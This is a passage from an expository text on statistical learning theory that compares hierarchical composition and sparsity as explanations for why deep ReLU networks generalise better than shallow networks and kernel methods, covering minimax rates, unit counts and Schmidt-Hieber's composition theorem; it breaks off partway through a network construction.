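# Sparsity and hierarchical composition as explanations for why deep networks generalise better than shallow ones

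## The estimation problem, and what depth and sparsity mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. It computes in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A network generalises well when it is also accurate on inputs outside the examples. Since about 2012, networks with many layers have generalised well on images, speech and text, where a single input can have thousands of coordinates and classical statistics suggests that no realistic number of examples should be enough.

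That pessimism comes from considering the worst case when all we know about the function behind the data is that it is smooth. If real tasks have more structure, a method that can use it may need far fewer examples. Theorists of deep learning have concentrated on two candidates for this structure. One is hierarchical composition, where the target is a composition of functions that each take few variables. The other is sparsity, where a few large coefficients on suitable building blocks capture nearly the whole target. Regression is the usual setting for comparing them.

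### Regression and its speed limit

A learner observes $n$ independent pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$ with

$$Y_i = f_0(X_i) + \varepsilon_i .$$

Each input $X_i$ is a point in the cube $[0,1]^d$, $f_0$ is the unknown target, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise independent of the inputs. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, works in this model with standard normal noise. An estimator is any rule that turns the sample into a function $\hat f$, and its prediction error is

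$$R(\hat f, f_0) = E\big[(\hat f(X) - f_0(X))^2\big],$$

where $X$ is a fresh input. The noise in a fresh output adds its own variance to any squared error, whatever the method, so $R$ measures only the avoidable part.

One target tells us little about a method, since a lucky guess can be right. Statisticians therefore fix a class $\mathcal F$ of possible targets and look at the minimax risk, which Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019), in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, write as

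$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{f_0 \in \mathcal F} R(\hat f, f_0).$$

An estimator's worst-case error is its error on the target in the class that it estimates least well. The minimax rate is the rate at which the smallest worst-case error achievable by any estimator shrinks as $n$ grows. No method can have a worst-case error that shrinks faster, even with unlimited computing time.

The classical class contains the $\beta$-smooth functions. For $\beta = 2$ this means, roughly, bounded curvature: the first derivatives exist and cannot change abruptly. A larger $\beta$ demands more derivatives. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, established the rate for such functions. He stated it for the unsquared distance; squared, to match $R$, it is

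$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. If we cut the cube into cells of side $h$ and fit a low-degree polynomial in each, there are $h^{-d}$ cells, so each holds about $nh^d$ examples. Noise then leaves a squared error of about $1/(nh^d)$. The polynomial approximates a $\beta$-smooth function to within about $h^\beta$, which adds a squared error of about $h^{2\beta}$. The two errors are equal when $h = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, and substituting this value gives Stone's rate. Stone also proved that no method can improve the exponent.

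For $\beta = 2$, the rate is $n^{-4/(4+d)}$, which Lafferty and Wasserman (2008), in *Rodeo*, call "impractically slow" when $d$ is large. With $d = 8$ the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, and halving the error takes eight times as many examples. With $d = 100$ it is $n^{-1/26}$, and halving the error takes $2^{26}$ times as many, or about 67 million. If all the constants were one, an error of 0.1 would need a thousand examples at $d = 8$ and $10^{26}$ at $d = 100$. Recovering the $n^{-1/3}$ rate at $d = 100$ through extra smoothness would require raising $\beta$ from 2 to 25.

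This is the curse of dimensionality, and it increases the number of parameters needed as well as the number of examples. A network with one intermediate layer needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-d/\beta}$ units to approximate every $\beta$-smooth function to accuracy $\epsilon$ (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016, *Why and When Can Deep*). For $\beta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is around $10^4$ units at $d = 8$ and $10^{50}$ at $d = 100$.

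Stone's bound also applies to deep networks. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) derives a rate for them on smooth targets that matches Stone's up to a logarithmic factor, so they are nearly optimal on this class. Explaining their success in high dimensions therefore requires some further property of the targets or the data.

### Shallow networks, deep networks and linear estimators

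The standard nonlinear function in this theory is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$. A shallow network has one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\, \sigma(w_k^\top x - b_k).$$

Training adjusts all of the $v_k$, $w_k$ and $b_k$. Each unit is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises linearly on the other, so the whole function consists of linear pieces that meet along $K$ creases, which move during training. The width is the number of units, $K$. A deep network has $L \geq 2$ hidden layers, and $L$ is its depth. From the second hidden layer on, the inputs to each unit are functions that already have creases, and the unit bends them again.

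The number of hidden layers in a "deep" network varies widely. Schmidt-Hieber's main theorem uses a number that grows like $\log n$, while other results need only two. Papers also count layers differently. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) counts layers of weights, so it calls a network with one hidden layer "two-layer". The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) calls the same network "1-layer" and uses "2-layer" for a network with two hidden layers, which counts as deep here. Counting hidden layers avoids the confusion.

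The third kind of method is the linear estimator, whose prediction has the form

$$\hat f(x) = a_1(x)\,Y_1 + a_2(x)\,Y_2 + \cdots + a_n(x)\,Y_n .$$

The functions $a_i$ can depend on the training inputs in any way, but not on the outputs. As Suzuki (2018) points out in *Adaptivity of Deep ReLU Network for Learning*, such a method can be highly nonlinear in $x$ and still be linear in the outputs. Kernel ridge regression is the main example. The user chooses a similarity function in advance, and the prediction is $k(x)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} Y$, where the matrix $K$ holds the similarities between training inputs, $k(x)$ holds those between $x$ and the training inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty. The prediction is linear in $Y$ because the terms multiplying it don't depend on the outputs.

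A shallow network does not fit this form, because the training outputs influence where the creases go. If we freeze the $w_k$ and $b_k$ at random values and fit only the $v_k$ by penalised least squares, the network becomes a linear estimator. Lazy training comes close to this, because the internal features barely change and the network behaves like a kernel method.

So proving that deep networks beat kernel methods does not prove that they beat shallow networks, which can also beat kernel methods. In *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, Parhi and Nowak (2021) study a class of functions natural to one-hidden-layer networks. They assume that training reaches the global minimum of the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. The shallow network's error then shrinks with sample size $n$ like $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$, up to logarithms, while no linear estimator,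 and therefore no kernel method, can beat $n^{-3/(d+3)}$. At input dimension $d = 100$, the two exponents are about 0.51 and 0.03, so one hidden layer is enough to avoid the curse of dimensionality that kernel methods face on this class. The size of such gaps also depends on the data. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) found that kernel methods are at less of a disadvantage when the inputs share the low-dimensional structure of the target.

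The literature often blurs the distinction between shallow networks and linear or kernel methods. Hayakawa and Suzuki describe linear estimators as "representative of a class of shallow estimators", and Poggio and colleagues put kernel machines among "one layer architectures". *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) compares the neural tangent kernel, which describes a network under lazy training, with the best possible rate on compositional targets, so this is also a comparison with a kernel. Dandi and colleagues treat deep networks, shallow networks and kernels separately. On their hierarchical targets, networks with two hidden layers need fewer examples than networks with one, which need fewer than kernels.

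### Where the error comes from

In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet split a network's error into three parts. Approximation error is the gap between the target and the best function that a network of the given size can express. Estimation error arises because the learner picks the function that best fits $n$ noisy examples, which need not be the function closest to the target. Optimisation error arises when the training algorithm stops short of the best fit. A larger network reduces approximation error but tends to increase estimation error, which more examples reduce.

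Schmidt-Hieber proves an inequality in which all of these appear. For networks with $L$ hidden layers and at most $s$ nonzero weights, and for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$R(\hat f, f_0) \le (1+\delta)^2\Big(\inf_f \|f - f_0\|_\infty^2 + \Delta_n\Big) + C\,\frac{(s+1)\log\big(n(s+1)^L d\big)}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on $\delta$ and on a bound for the size of the functions. The infimum is the approximation error. The term $\Delta_n$ is the expected difference between the training error that the algorithm reaches and the lowest one available. The last term is the estimation error, and because of the logarithm of $(s+1)^L$ it grows roughly in proportion to depth. Extra layers have to pay for themselves through better approximation.

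The inequality also connects the two forms of the curse. On $\beta$-smooth targets, a network with $s$ weights can achieve a squared approximation error of about $s^{-2\beta/d}$, while its estimation error is about $s/n$. Balancing the two gives $s = n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$, which again leads to Stone's rate. If a smaller class of targets needs fewer weights for the same accuracy, the same balance gives a faster rate. The theorems on composition use this argument.

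They mostly do not analyse $\Delta_n$. Hayakawa and Suzuki assume ideal optimisation. Schmidt-Hieber keeps the term in his theorem and shows that it cannot be dropped, but does not calculate it for gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) points out that a fast rate for compositional targets therefore does not establish that standard gradient training discovers the composition. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) raises a similar concern about proofs that deep networks can approximate functions that shallow ones cannot. Such proofs leave open whether the deep network can learn those functions, so it is unclear whether they account for the advantage seen in practice.

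### Four meanings of sparsity

The word "sparse" turns up on both sides of the argument with different meanings.

*Few variables per constituent function.* Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a function of $d$ variables as compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many constituent functions, each of which depends on at most a small constant number of variables. Poggio and colleagues use this example with eight inputs:

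$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= h_1(x_1,x_2), \quad u_2 = h_2(x_3,x_4), \quad u_3 = h_3(x_5,x_6), \quad u_4 = h_4(x_7,x_8),\\
v_1 &= h_5(u_1,u_2), \quad v_2 = h_6(u_3,u_4),\\
f &= h_7(v_1,v_2).
\end{aligned}$$

The function can depend on all eight inputs even though each constituent takes at most two arguments. The definition also needs a smoothness condition. *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations* (2022) notes that limiting each constituent to a few variables is not enough, because by the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem every continuous function on the cube is a composition of additions and continuous functions of one variable. These one-variable functions can be so rough that learning them is no easier than learning the original.

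A target function is sparse in the sense of having *few large coefficients* if it is a weighted sum $\sum_i c_i \varphi_i$ of basis functions, such as wavelets (small localised waves at many positions and scales), and most of the $c_i$ are negligible. Hayakawa and Suzuki give the example of natural images, which can be reconstructed well from relatively few large wavelet coefficients. A function of one variable with a single jump is also sparse in this sense, but composition doesn't help with it because it already has only one variable.

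Sparsity can also mean that few of the network's weights are nonzero, which is a property of the network rather than the target. Schmidt-Hieber's bound on $s$ imposes this kind of sparsity. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, have it built in because each unit takes input only from a small patch. It is related to composition, since a network that copies the structure of a compositionally sparse target can leave out most connections. But the zeros may be unnecessary. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) obtains a rate that depends on the largest number of inputs to any constituent, without requiring any weights to be zero.

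*Few informative inputs.* The target depends on only $r$ of the $d$ coordinates and ignores the rest. For this case Yang and Tokdar (2014), in *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions*, derive a minimax risk of order

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+r)} + \frac{r}{n}\log\frac{d}{r}.$$

The first term is Stone's rate in $r$ dimensions, and the second is the error added by not knowing which coordinates matter. With $\beta = 2$, $r = 8$, $d = 100$ and a million examples, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.00002, even though there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight coordinates out of a hundred. Exploiting this sparsity doesn't require a neural network. Lafferty and Wasserman's method is a local smoother that narrows its averaging window along a coordinate only where doing so changes the estimate, and under their assumptions it comes close to the $r$-dimensional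 rate.

If the inputs lie on a curved surface of dimension $m$ inside the cube, $m$ replaces $d$ in Stone's rate. Yang and Tokdar note that various regression techniques achieve this rate without being given the surface. Low-dimensional data may therefore explain why learning in high dimensions is feasible, without giving depth any special role.

### The two explanations

According to the composition explanation, deep networks generalise well because real targets are compositionally sparse and layers can reproduce that structure. In the eight-variable example, a deep network can assign one group of units to each $h$ and feed the results forward, so it estimates seven functions of two variables instead of one function of eight. If every constituent has smoothness 2, the rate improves from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-2/3}$, and the exponent stays the same when the tree grows to hundreds of inputs. A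 shallow network has no intermediate results to pass on, so on this account it has to treat the target as a general function of all its variables. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) credits Kohler and Krzyżak with the first proof, in 2017, that deep networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality in this regression setting. Danhofer and colleagues take the idea furthest, arguing that most practically relevant functions have such a structure and that it drives the success of deep learning.

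The sparse-expansion explanation starts from uneven targets, such as functions that are flat in one region and jagged in another, or smooth apart from a few jumps. A few large coefficients describe such a target, but which coefficients are large depends on where the irregularities are. A linear estimator has to fix its $a_i$ without using the outputs. If it uses fine resolution everywhere, it fits noise in the flat regions, and if it uses coarse resolution everywhere, it blurs the jumps. A network can use the outputs to concentrate its creases where they are needed, which Suzuki calls adaptivity. Suzuki's construction uses depth to form the building blocks of the expansion. Several ReLU layers together approximate a B-spline, a smooth bump made of polynomial pieces, and the network then adds up shifted and rescaled copies of that bump.

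## Why a network shaped like the target needs fewer parameters

The composition explanation starts with the number of units a network needs to approximate the target within $\epsilon$ at every input, before considering data or noise. Mhaskar and Poggio (2016), in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, set out the general argument, and Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio, in *When and Why Are Deep Networks Better than Shallow Ones?*, gave a short proof for binary trees. Later work usually cites the review by Poggio and colleagues, which collects these results.

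### The target as a graph

Any composed function can be drawn as a directed graph. Each node is a constituent function, the arrows into a node carry its inputs, and the arrows out carry its value to other nodes. The arrows never form a loop, and the top node has no outgoing arrow because its value is the value of the whole function. For the eight-variable example above, the graph is a binary tree with $h_1$ to $h_4$ at the bottom, $h_5$ and $h_6$ in the middle, and $h_7$ at the top. A full binary tree with $d$ inputs has $d-1$ nodes in $\log_2 d$ levels.

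Poggio and colleagues call such functions hierarchically local because each node takes only a few inputs, however many the whole function has. The graph need not be a tree, because one node can feed several others. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the realistic example of sensor networks, in which small clusters of sensors combine their readings locally before sending anything on.

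The same function can have more than one compositional graph. Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap (2025), in *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that $\tan^{-1}x - \tan^{-1}y$ is a difference of two one-variable functions and also, for suitable $x$ and $y$, a single one-variable function applied to $(x-y)/(1+xy)$. They conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether a function is compositional. It is better to ask whether the function fits a particular graph, and the theorems below fix the graph in advance.

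The matching network copies the graph, replacing each node with a small subnetwork that takes the node's two inputs, passes them through one hidden layer of $Q$ units, and outputs one number. That output is a weighted sum, and the next subnetwork begins by taking weighted sums, so the two steps merge and the output needs no separate layer. The network for eight inputs therefore has three hidden layers and $7Q$ units. For $d$ inputs it has $\log_2 d$ hidden layers and $(d-1)Q$ units.

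### How errors pass upward

Each subnetwork only approximates its constituent, and every subnetwork above the bottom level also receives slightly wrong inputs. Suppose a node should compute $h(u,v)$, but the network has $\hat h$ in place of $h$ and receives $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ from below. Adding and subtracting $h(\hat u,\hat v)$ gives

$$|h(u,v)-\hat h(\hat u,\hat v)| \;\le\; |h(u,v)-h(\hat u,\hat v)| \;+\; |h(\hat u,\hat v)-\hat h(\hat u,\hat v)| .$$

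The last term is the subnetwork's own error, which we can hold below some $\delta$ by giving it enough units. The term before it is the inherited error, and here the constituents have to be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the inputs changes the output by at most a fixed multiple. If that multiple is $L$ times the larger of the two input errors, the error $e_k$ at level $k$ satisfies

$$e_1 \le \delta, \qquad e_k \le \delta + L\,e_{k-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_\ell \le \delta\,(1+L+\cdots+L^{\ell-1}).$$

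When $L \le 1$, the errors at worst add up across levels, so the eight-input tree has an error of at most $3\delta$. The theorems for smooth activations meet this condition because their function class requires the maximum size of each constituent function, plus the maximum sizes of all its partial derivatives up to order $m$, to total at most one.

Steeper constituent functions make the error bound larger. With $L=2$ the bound for the eight-input tree is $7\delta$, and for a full binary tree with $d$ inputs it is $(d-1)\delta$, which is still manageable. But a chain that adds one new input per level has $d-1$ levels, and its bound is $(2^{d-1}-1)\delta$. The curse of dimensionality can thus return through the constants even when every node has two inputs. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* accounts for error growth in a similar way. With $\ell$ levels,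 its theorem requires an accuracy of $\epsilon/(\ell(C+1)^\ell)$ at each node, for a constant $C$.

The argument also depends on measuring error at the worst input instead of on average. Mhaskar and Poggio (2019), in *Function approximation by deep networks*, explain that $h$ acts on $(u,v)$ while $\hat h$ acts on $(\hat u,\hat v)$, which has a different distribution. A subnetwork with a small average error on one distribution could have a large error on the other. A bound that holds at every point avoids this problem and also limits the prediction error for any distribution of inputs.

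### Counting the units

The shallow count goes through polynomials. A polynomial of degree $q$ can approximate a function of $d$ variables with $m$ derivatives to within about $q^{-m}$, where $m$ plays the part of $\beta$ in Stone's rate. Such a polynomial has about $q^d$ coefficients, and a shallow network needs about $q^d$ units to reproduce it. We can see how units produce powers from a small case. If the activation $\sigma$ is smooth and $t$ is small, then

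$$\frac{\sigma(b+tx)+\sigma(b-tx)-2\sigma(b)}{t^2\,\sigma''(b)} \approx x^2 ,$$

and longer combinations of the same kind give higher powers and products. Setting $q^{-m}=\epsilon$ turns $q^d$ into

$$N_{\text{shallow}} \approx \epsilon^{-d/m}.$$

For the deep network, the same result applies to each constituent separately, with two variables in place of $d$. Each subnetwork needs about $\epsilon^{-2/m}$ units, and there are $d-1$ of them:

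$$N_{\text{deep}} \approx (d-1)\,\epsilon^{-2/m}.$$

With $d=8$, $m=2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the shallow count is $0.01^{-4}=10^8$ and the deep count is $7\times 0.01^{-1}=700$. These figures leave out constants, which can depend on $d$ and $m$. We can restore one of them. An error of 0.01 at the top of the tree requires an accuracy of about 0.0033 at each node, which raises the deep count to 2,100.

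| Inputs $d$ | Smoothness $m$ | Accuracy $\epsilon$ | Shallow | Matching deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.01 | $10^8$ | 700 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.001 | $10^{12}$ | 7,000 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.01 | $10^{16}$ | 1,500 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.01 | $10^4$ | 70 |

Doubling the number of inputs squares the shallow count but only about doubles the deep one. Extra smoothness narrows the gap.

Both theorems assume an activation that is infinitely differentiable and not a polynomial, which excludes the ReLU. For ReLU networks and targets with Lipschitz constant $L$, Poggio and colleagues give counts of $(L/\epsilon)^d$ for shallow networks and $(d-1)(L/\epsilon)^2$ for deep ones. With $d=8$, $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, these are $10^{16}$ and 70,000. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) states the deep version for $s$ inputs per node, where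 the exponent 2 becomes $s$.

The number of units in a network doesn't measure the size of its weights. The formula for $x^2$ divides by $t^2$, so the output weights grow without limit as $t$ shrinks to improve the accuracy. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito, 2026) limits the total size of the weights instead of their number. It still obtains rates that avoid the curse of dimensionality for targets on directed graphs, including binary trees, so the deep network's advantage does not depend on unbounded weights.

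For a general graph, where node $v$ has $d_v$ inputs and smoothness $m_v$, the deep count is

$$N_{\text{deep}} \approx \sum_{v} \epsilon^{-d_v/m_v},$$

and for small $\epsilon$ the node with the largest ratio $d_v/m_v$ dominates. Few inputs and high smoothness are therefore interchangeable to some extent. The function $|x^2-y^2|$ has only two variables, but its creases make it merely Lipschitz, so treating it as a general Lipschitz function costs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ parameters. Poggio and colleagues split it into a polynomial, which is cheap, and the absolute value, a rough function of one variable. The cost falls to about $\epsilon^{-1}$, or from 10,000 to 100 at $\epsilon=0.01$.

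In practice nobody knows the target's graph. A network can still represent the target if its own graph contains the target's, but the number of parameters then depends on the larger graph. A network with many surplus connections has to fit all of its parameters, unless training or a penalty sets most of them to zero.

### Why composition alone is not enough

The exponents in the general count depend on how many inputs each node takes. If any node takes all $d$ inputs and has smoothness $m$, its subnetwork alone needs about $\epsilon^{-d/m}$ units, and adding layers above or below it does not reduce that number. A badly chosen graph can also increase the number of units needed. Mhaskar and colleagues describe a node that depends on three variables but receives five inputs, because some of the variables reach it by more than one route. A network that copies this graph has to approximate a function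 of five variables instead of three.

Small nodes alone do not give deep networks an advantage over shallow ones. The sum $x_1+\cdots+x_8$ can be drawn as a tree of seven two-input additions, but depth does not help because a linear function needs no nonlinear layers. It also does not help with a sum of curved one-variable functions, $g_1(x_1)+\cdots+g_8(x_8)$. A shallow network can use a separate group of units for each coordinate and add up the results, which takes about $8\epsilon^{-1/m}$ units, or 80 for $m=2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. Because each piece has only one input, one hidden layer is enough to avoid the curse of dimensionality. Depth becomes useful when a nonlinear function acts on the results of other functions, as in repeated multiplication, which Poggio and colleagues treat as the prototype.

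The number of nodes in the graph matters too. Any polynomial can be computed by adding and multiplying two numbers at a time, so a composition of two-input operations can approximate any continuous function on the cube. But a general polynomial in $d$ variables, of degree up to $k$ in each, has $(k+1)^d$ terms, and its graph grows accordingly. The definition of compositional sparsity therefore limits the graph to polynomially many nodes.

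Reducing the number of inputs to each node can mean giving up smoothness. Mhaskar and colleagues cite Vitushkin's theorem that, for every $r \ge 1$, some $r$ times continuously differentiable functions of $d$ variables cannot be represented by composing equally smooth functions of fewer variables. Requiring smooth nodes with two inputs therefore excludes some smooth targets.

So the composition argument already includes a form of sparsity, since each constituent depends on few variables. That keeps the exponent small, and depth lets the network use this property when the constituents are nested. The theorems do not require the target to have few large coefficients in any expansion.

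### Why weight sharing is not the main source of the gain

Convolutional networks save parameters by limiting each unit to a small patch and by using the same weights for units at different positions in a layer. The second method, called weight sharing, may not account for most of the saving.

In the eight-input tree, weight sharing corresponds to $h_1=h_2=h_3=h_4$ and $h_5=h_6$, which leaves three distinct constituent functions instead of seven. This reduces the number of separately adjustable units from 700 to 300 in the worked example, and from $(d-1)\epsilon^{-2/m}$ to $(\log_2 d)\,\epsilon^{-2/m}$ in general. Weight sharing doesn't change the exponent of $\epsilon$, and it saves far less than restricting each node to two inputs, which reduced the count from $10^8$ to 700.

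Poggio and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained two convolutional networks with four convolutional layers each, one with shared weights and one with separate weights at every position. They also trained fully connected networks of two and five layers, in which every unit receives the whole previous layer. The two networks with local patches did much better than both fully connected ones, and Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio report that they performed similarly to each other. Depth without locality was therefore not enough on this task. But the experiment had no shallow network with local patches, so it gives little evidence of how much depth adds once locality is in place.

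### What the shallow bound covers

Poggio and colleagues describe the shallow-network count $\epsilon^{-d/m}$ as the best possible, but the proof covers a different class of functions from the tree-shaped targets. If the count were also the best possible for tree-shaped targets, the theorems would separate deep networks from shallow ones.

The lower bound on the number of parameters needed for general smooth functions comes from a 1989 theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli about nonlinear widths. The theorem covers any method that describes each target by $N$ numbers, which must vary continuously with the target, and then rebuilds an approximation from those numbers by any rule. For each such method, the error on some $m$-smooth function of $d$ variables is at least a constant times $N^{-m/d}$, so no such method can approximate every $m$-smooth function to within error $\epsilon$ using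 far fewer than $\epsilon^{-d/m}$ parameters. But tree-shaped functions are a small part of the smooth functions, and the hard function in this theorem may not be one of them.

Poggio and colleagues write that it "seems natural to assume" an exponential lower bound for compositional targets, based on the intuition that a shallow network cannot exploit the tree. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (Poggio, Banburski and Liao, 2019) repeats the sentence. The intuition fails for a sum of one-variable functions, whose structure a shallow network does exploit. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (Rolnick and Tegmark, 2017) states the result more carefully, saying that the count for deep networks is exponentially smaller than the "best known upper bounds" for shallow ones. Danhofer and colleagues later omit this qualification and restate the theorem as though the exponential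 shallow count were the best possible for compositionally sparse targets themselves.

Widths cannot supply the missing proof that shallow networks do worse on the compositional class, because they apply to every method with continuously varying parameters, whatever its architecture. Mhaskar and Poggio (2016) calculate that the width of this class shrinks at the fast rate set by the largest number of inputs to any node. A lower bound that rules out shallow networks on this class has to use a limitation specific to networks with one hidden layer.

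Poggio and colleagues attempt such a proof for targets of the form $f_2(f_1(x))$, where $f_1$ takes all $d$ inputs and $f_2$ takes one. They state that, up to constants, a shallow network with $N$ units has a worst-case error of at least $2^{-N/(d-1)}$, while a network with two hidden layers achieves $N^{-4/d}$. For $d=8$ and an error of 0.01, the shallow network needs at least 47 units, and the deep network is guaranteed to reach that error with 10,000. Both bounds could hold even if the shallow network needed fewer units, so they don't establish an advantage for depth.

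The guaranteed advantage of deep networks also depends heavily on the requirement that parameters vary continuously with the target. In their 2019 paper, Mhaskar and Poggio compare guarantees for networks with $N$ units and 1,024 inputs on a class of functions suited to ReLU-type networks. With continuous parameters, the shallow error shrinks like $N^{-1/512}$ and the error of a matching binary-tree network like $N^{-1}$. Without the requirement, the rates are about $N^{-0.50}$ and $N^{-1.25}$. Halving the shallow error takes $2^{512}$ times as many units under the first guarantee and about four times as many under the second. Mhaskar and Poggio associate continuity with training on samples of the target, but trained networks may not meet this requirement, because the weights that best fit a dataset can jump when the data change slightly.

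The theorems therefore prove that a deep network of the right shape avoids the curse of dimensionality on tree-shaped targets, but not that shallow networks suffer from it there. Proving that requires arguments about particular functions, and the resulting numbers can be far from the general count. Rolnick and Tegmark prove that a shallow network with a suitable smooth activation needs exactly 256 units to approximate the product of eight inputs to arbitrarily high accuracy, while a deep one needs at most 32.

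## From fewer parameters to faster learning rates

If a target needs fewer parameters, learning it should also take fewer examples, because every parameter we fit to noisy data adds error. When every constituent of the target has only $t$ inputs, $t$ replaces $d$ in the balance of errors behind Stone's rate, which suggests a rate of $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+t)}$. Schmidt-Hieber proved that deep ReLU networks reach this rate up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can have a better exponent.

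### Stages and effective smoothness

Schmidt-Hieber writes the target as a sequence of stages,

$$f_0 = g_q \circ g_{q-1} \circ \cdots \circ g_1 \circ g_0 .$$

Stage $g_i$ takes $d_i$ numbers and returns $d_{i+1}$ numbers, starting from $d_0=d$ inputs and ending with a single output. Each returned number is the value of one constituent function, which depends on at most $t_i$ of the $d_i$ numbers and has smoothness $\beta_i$. In the eight-input tree, $h_1$ to $h_4$ form $g_0$, $h_5$ and $h_6$ form $g_1$, and $h_7$ is $g_2$, so $q=2$ and every $t_i$ is 2. These stages describe the target function, and the network can have a different number of layers. A target may have several such descriptions, and the theorem holds for each, so we can use the one that gives the fastest rate.

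Smoothness can be a fraction here. A function has smoothness $\beta \le 1$ if changing its input by $\delta$ changes its output by at most a constant times $\delta^\beta$. Lipschitz functions have smoothness 1, and the square root on $[0,1]$ has smoothness $1/2$.

A stage with smoothness below 1 magnifies small errors from the stages before it. Near zero, for example, an error of 0.0001 in the input of a square root becomes an error of 0.01 in its output. The effective smoothness allows for this:

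$$\beta_i^* = \beta_i \prod_{\ell=i+1}^{q} \min(\beta_\ell, 1).$$

Later stages with smoothness 1 or more leave $\beta_i$ as it is. They cannot raise it, because even a very smooth function may just pass its input on, roughness included. The rate is then

$$\phi_n = \max_{i=0,\dots,q} \; n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)},$$

so the slowest stage determines the speed of the whole.

For the eight-input tree with $\beta=2$ throughout, every $\beta_i^*$ and every $t_i$ is 2, so the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ for a general function of eight variables. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 requires about $10^3$ examples for the tree and $10^6$ for the general function.

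If the target is instead the square root of the tree's output, the new stage has one input and smoothness $1/2$, and it halves the effective smoothness of everything below it. The rate drops to $n^{-1/2}$, and an error of 0.01 takes $10^4$ examples. With four square roots in a row, the rate is $n^{-1/9}$ and the same error takes $10^{18}$ examples. Adding Lipschitz stages to a target therefore does not change the exponent, but adding a few rough stages can make the rate as slow as it is under the curse of dimensionality.

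A constituent with many inputs does not always slow the rate. In an additive model, $f_1(x_1)+\cdots+f_d(x_d)$, the final sum takes all $d$ inputs. But a sum has derivatives of every order, so we can set its smoothness as high as we like, and the rate is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, where $\beta$ is the smoothness of the one-variable functions. Schmidt-Hieber obtains the same rate for a weighted sum of a fixed number of products, where each product multiplies together one function of $x_1$, one of $x_2$, and so on up to $x_d$. This resembles a sparse expansion with one product per term, except that a series method needs to know the one-variable functions in advance, while the network learns them from the data.

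The theorem applies to networks whose weights are all between $-1$ and 1, with about $n\phi_n\log n$ of them nonzero. If the network's training error is close enough to the lowest that such networks can reach, then

$$R(\hat f, f_0) \le C'\,\phi_n\, L \log^2 n .$$

With depth $L$ proportional to $\log n$, the bound becomes $\phi_n\log^3 n$. The constant $C'$ does not depend on $n$ but does depend on the number of inputs $d$, so only the exponent is independent of $d$.

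The logarithms matter at realistic sample sizes. At $n=1{,}000$, $\log^3 n$ is about 330, which raises the tree's 0.01 to 3.3, too large to be useful. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the factor $L\log^2 n$ is probably an artefact of the proof. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* supports this view, since its rate replaces $n$ with $n/\log n$ and has no other logarithms. With all constants set to one, the number of examples needed for an error of 0.01 is as follows, where $r$ is $2/3$ for the tree and $1/3$ for the general function.

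| Bound | Eight-input tree | General function of 8 variables |
|---|---|---|
| $n^{-r}$ | $1.0\times10^3$ | $1.0\times10^6$ |
| $(\log n/n)^{r}$ | $9.1\times10^3$ | $1.7\times10^7$ |
| $n^{-r}\log^3 n$ | $8.0\times10^8$ | $1.6\times10^{21}$ |

The tree's figure is far lower in every row, but the older bound cannot explain learning from modest sample sizes. The 2026 paper gives a more extreme example, a function with smoothness 1 and ten inputs, for which the bound $n^{-1/6}\log^4 n$ keeps rising until $n$ passes $10^{10}$.

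### Building the network by folding

The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and piecewise linear methods usually cannot exploit smoothness above 2. The theorem has no such limit because its proof uses many small linear pieces to approximate polynomials accurately.

It starts with a tent-shaped function on $[0,1]$,

$$R_1(x)=\sigma(x/2)-\sigma(x-1/2),$$

which rises to $1/4$ at the midpoint and falls back to zero. Passing its output through a second, smaller tent folds it, giving a function $R_2$ with two peaks of height $1/16$, at $x=1/4$ and $x=3/4$. Every further fold doubles the number of peaks and divides their height by four. The folded functions add up to a parabola:

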